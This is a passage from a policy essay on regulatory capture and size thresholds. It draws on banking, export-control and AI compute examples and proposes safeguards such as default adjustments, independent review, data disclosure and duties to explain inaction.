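A lower threshold can also benefit an industry's leaders, because the cost of compliance may keep smaller competitors out. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about Anthropic's proposal of 10^25.

The size of a threshold change is better evidence of the reasons for it than its direction. If a threshold rises about as much as prices or GDP, drift is enough to explain the change. Growth explained only a small part of the 2018 increase, so its supporters needed a separate argument that regional banks were safe. Some of them believed that argument, and Roberts's findings suggest that others were protecting local lending. Both motives differ from wanting to serve the banks, though the banks benefited either way.

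It also matters whether officials checked what companies told them. Relying on developers' figures for training compute is partly unavoidable. The 2002 increase in the computer export limit is more troubling, because officials accepted an industry forecast they could have checked. A regulator who depends on one side for information will tend to see the problem as that side does, even without a bribe or job offer.

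Even honest regulators face unequal pressure. Suppose a higher threshold would save ten companies $20 million each and raise the expected damage from accidents by $400 million. The public would lose twice as much as the companies gain. But the loss would be spread over 330 million people, at about $1.21 each, so hardly anyone would have a reason to read the proposal, while each company could reasonably spend millions supporting it.

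Igan and Lambert point out that an industry will notice and expose a rule that is too strict, while the public is unlikely to notice one that is too lenient. Companies complain immediately about a threshold that is too low, but nothing visible happens with one that is too high until a bank fails or a model causes harm. Even then, the regulator can point to many other causes.

But the costs of a strict threshold aren't always concentrated. Roberts cites research showing that banks under Dodd-Frank's stricter standards lent less to small businesses in poorer areas. Those borrowers were as unorganized as the taxpayers the standards protected, and banks could represent them only when their interests coincided.

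### Safeguards

The merger thresholds and the FDIC's new index show that automatic adjustment can overcome inaction. Where no good index exists, a law can specify what happens if regulators miss a review. Suppose a compute threshold of 10^26 fell to 5 × 10^25 after a missed annual deadline. Even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, the threshold would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 to keep covering the same capability, so the default would make only part of the necessary cut. Developers, who have the data, would still have a strong reason to supply it on time. But anyone who wanted a lower threshold could gain by delaying the review.

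Independent reviewers help only if they can act before the decision. GAO repeatedly criticized the president's reports on computer exports, but the limits rose anyway. A stronger rule would delay any increase until a reviewer had published an assessment, with a short deadline to keep the review from becoming another long congressional waiting period. Reviewers would need access to developers' records and would have to disclose their own funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that AI companies directly influence the research these assessments would depend on.

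Publishing data would let outsiders check the arguments. Igan and Lambert propose that regulators disclose, after a delay if necessary, the minutes, data and models behind each decision, their contacts with lobbyists, and how those contacts affected the result. Meeting logs are especially useful because they include people who never register as lobbyists. For AI, regulators could publish the number of models in each range of training compute without naming them. Anyone could then estimate how many models a proposed threshold would add or remove, as GAO did for cash reports. This would protect most trade secrets, although readers could probably guess whose models were at the top if there were only a handful.

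A duty to explain inaction would fill a gap in the EU AI Act, which requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary but not to explain a decision to leave it unchanged. The explanation could easily become a formality. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author argues that agencies often discuss comments to protect themselves in court. A useful duty would therefore require the regulator to state how many cases the threshold covers, which dangerous ones it is known to have missed, what value current conditions would imply, and why the regulator chose a different one. Even a detailed explanation can leave out the real reason, as the Fed's two accounts of its 2019 starting point suggest.

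Expiry dates are the riskiest of these safeguards. They force a decision, but they also give power to anyone who can block a renewal. If a whole AI safety law expired after three years, companies that disliked it would only have to prevent a vote, and its supporters might have to accept a much higher threshold to save the rest. It would be safer to let only the threshold expire and revert to a value written in the law, with the duties still in force.
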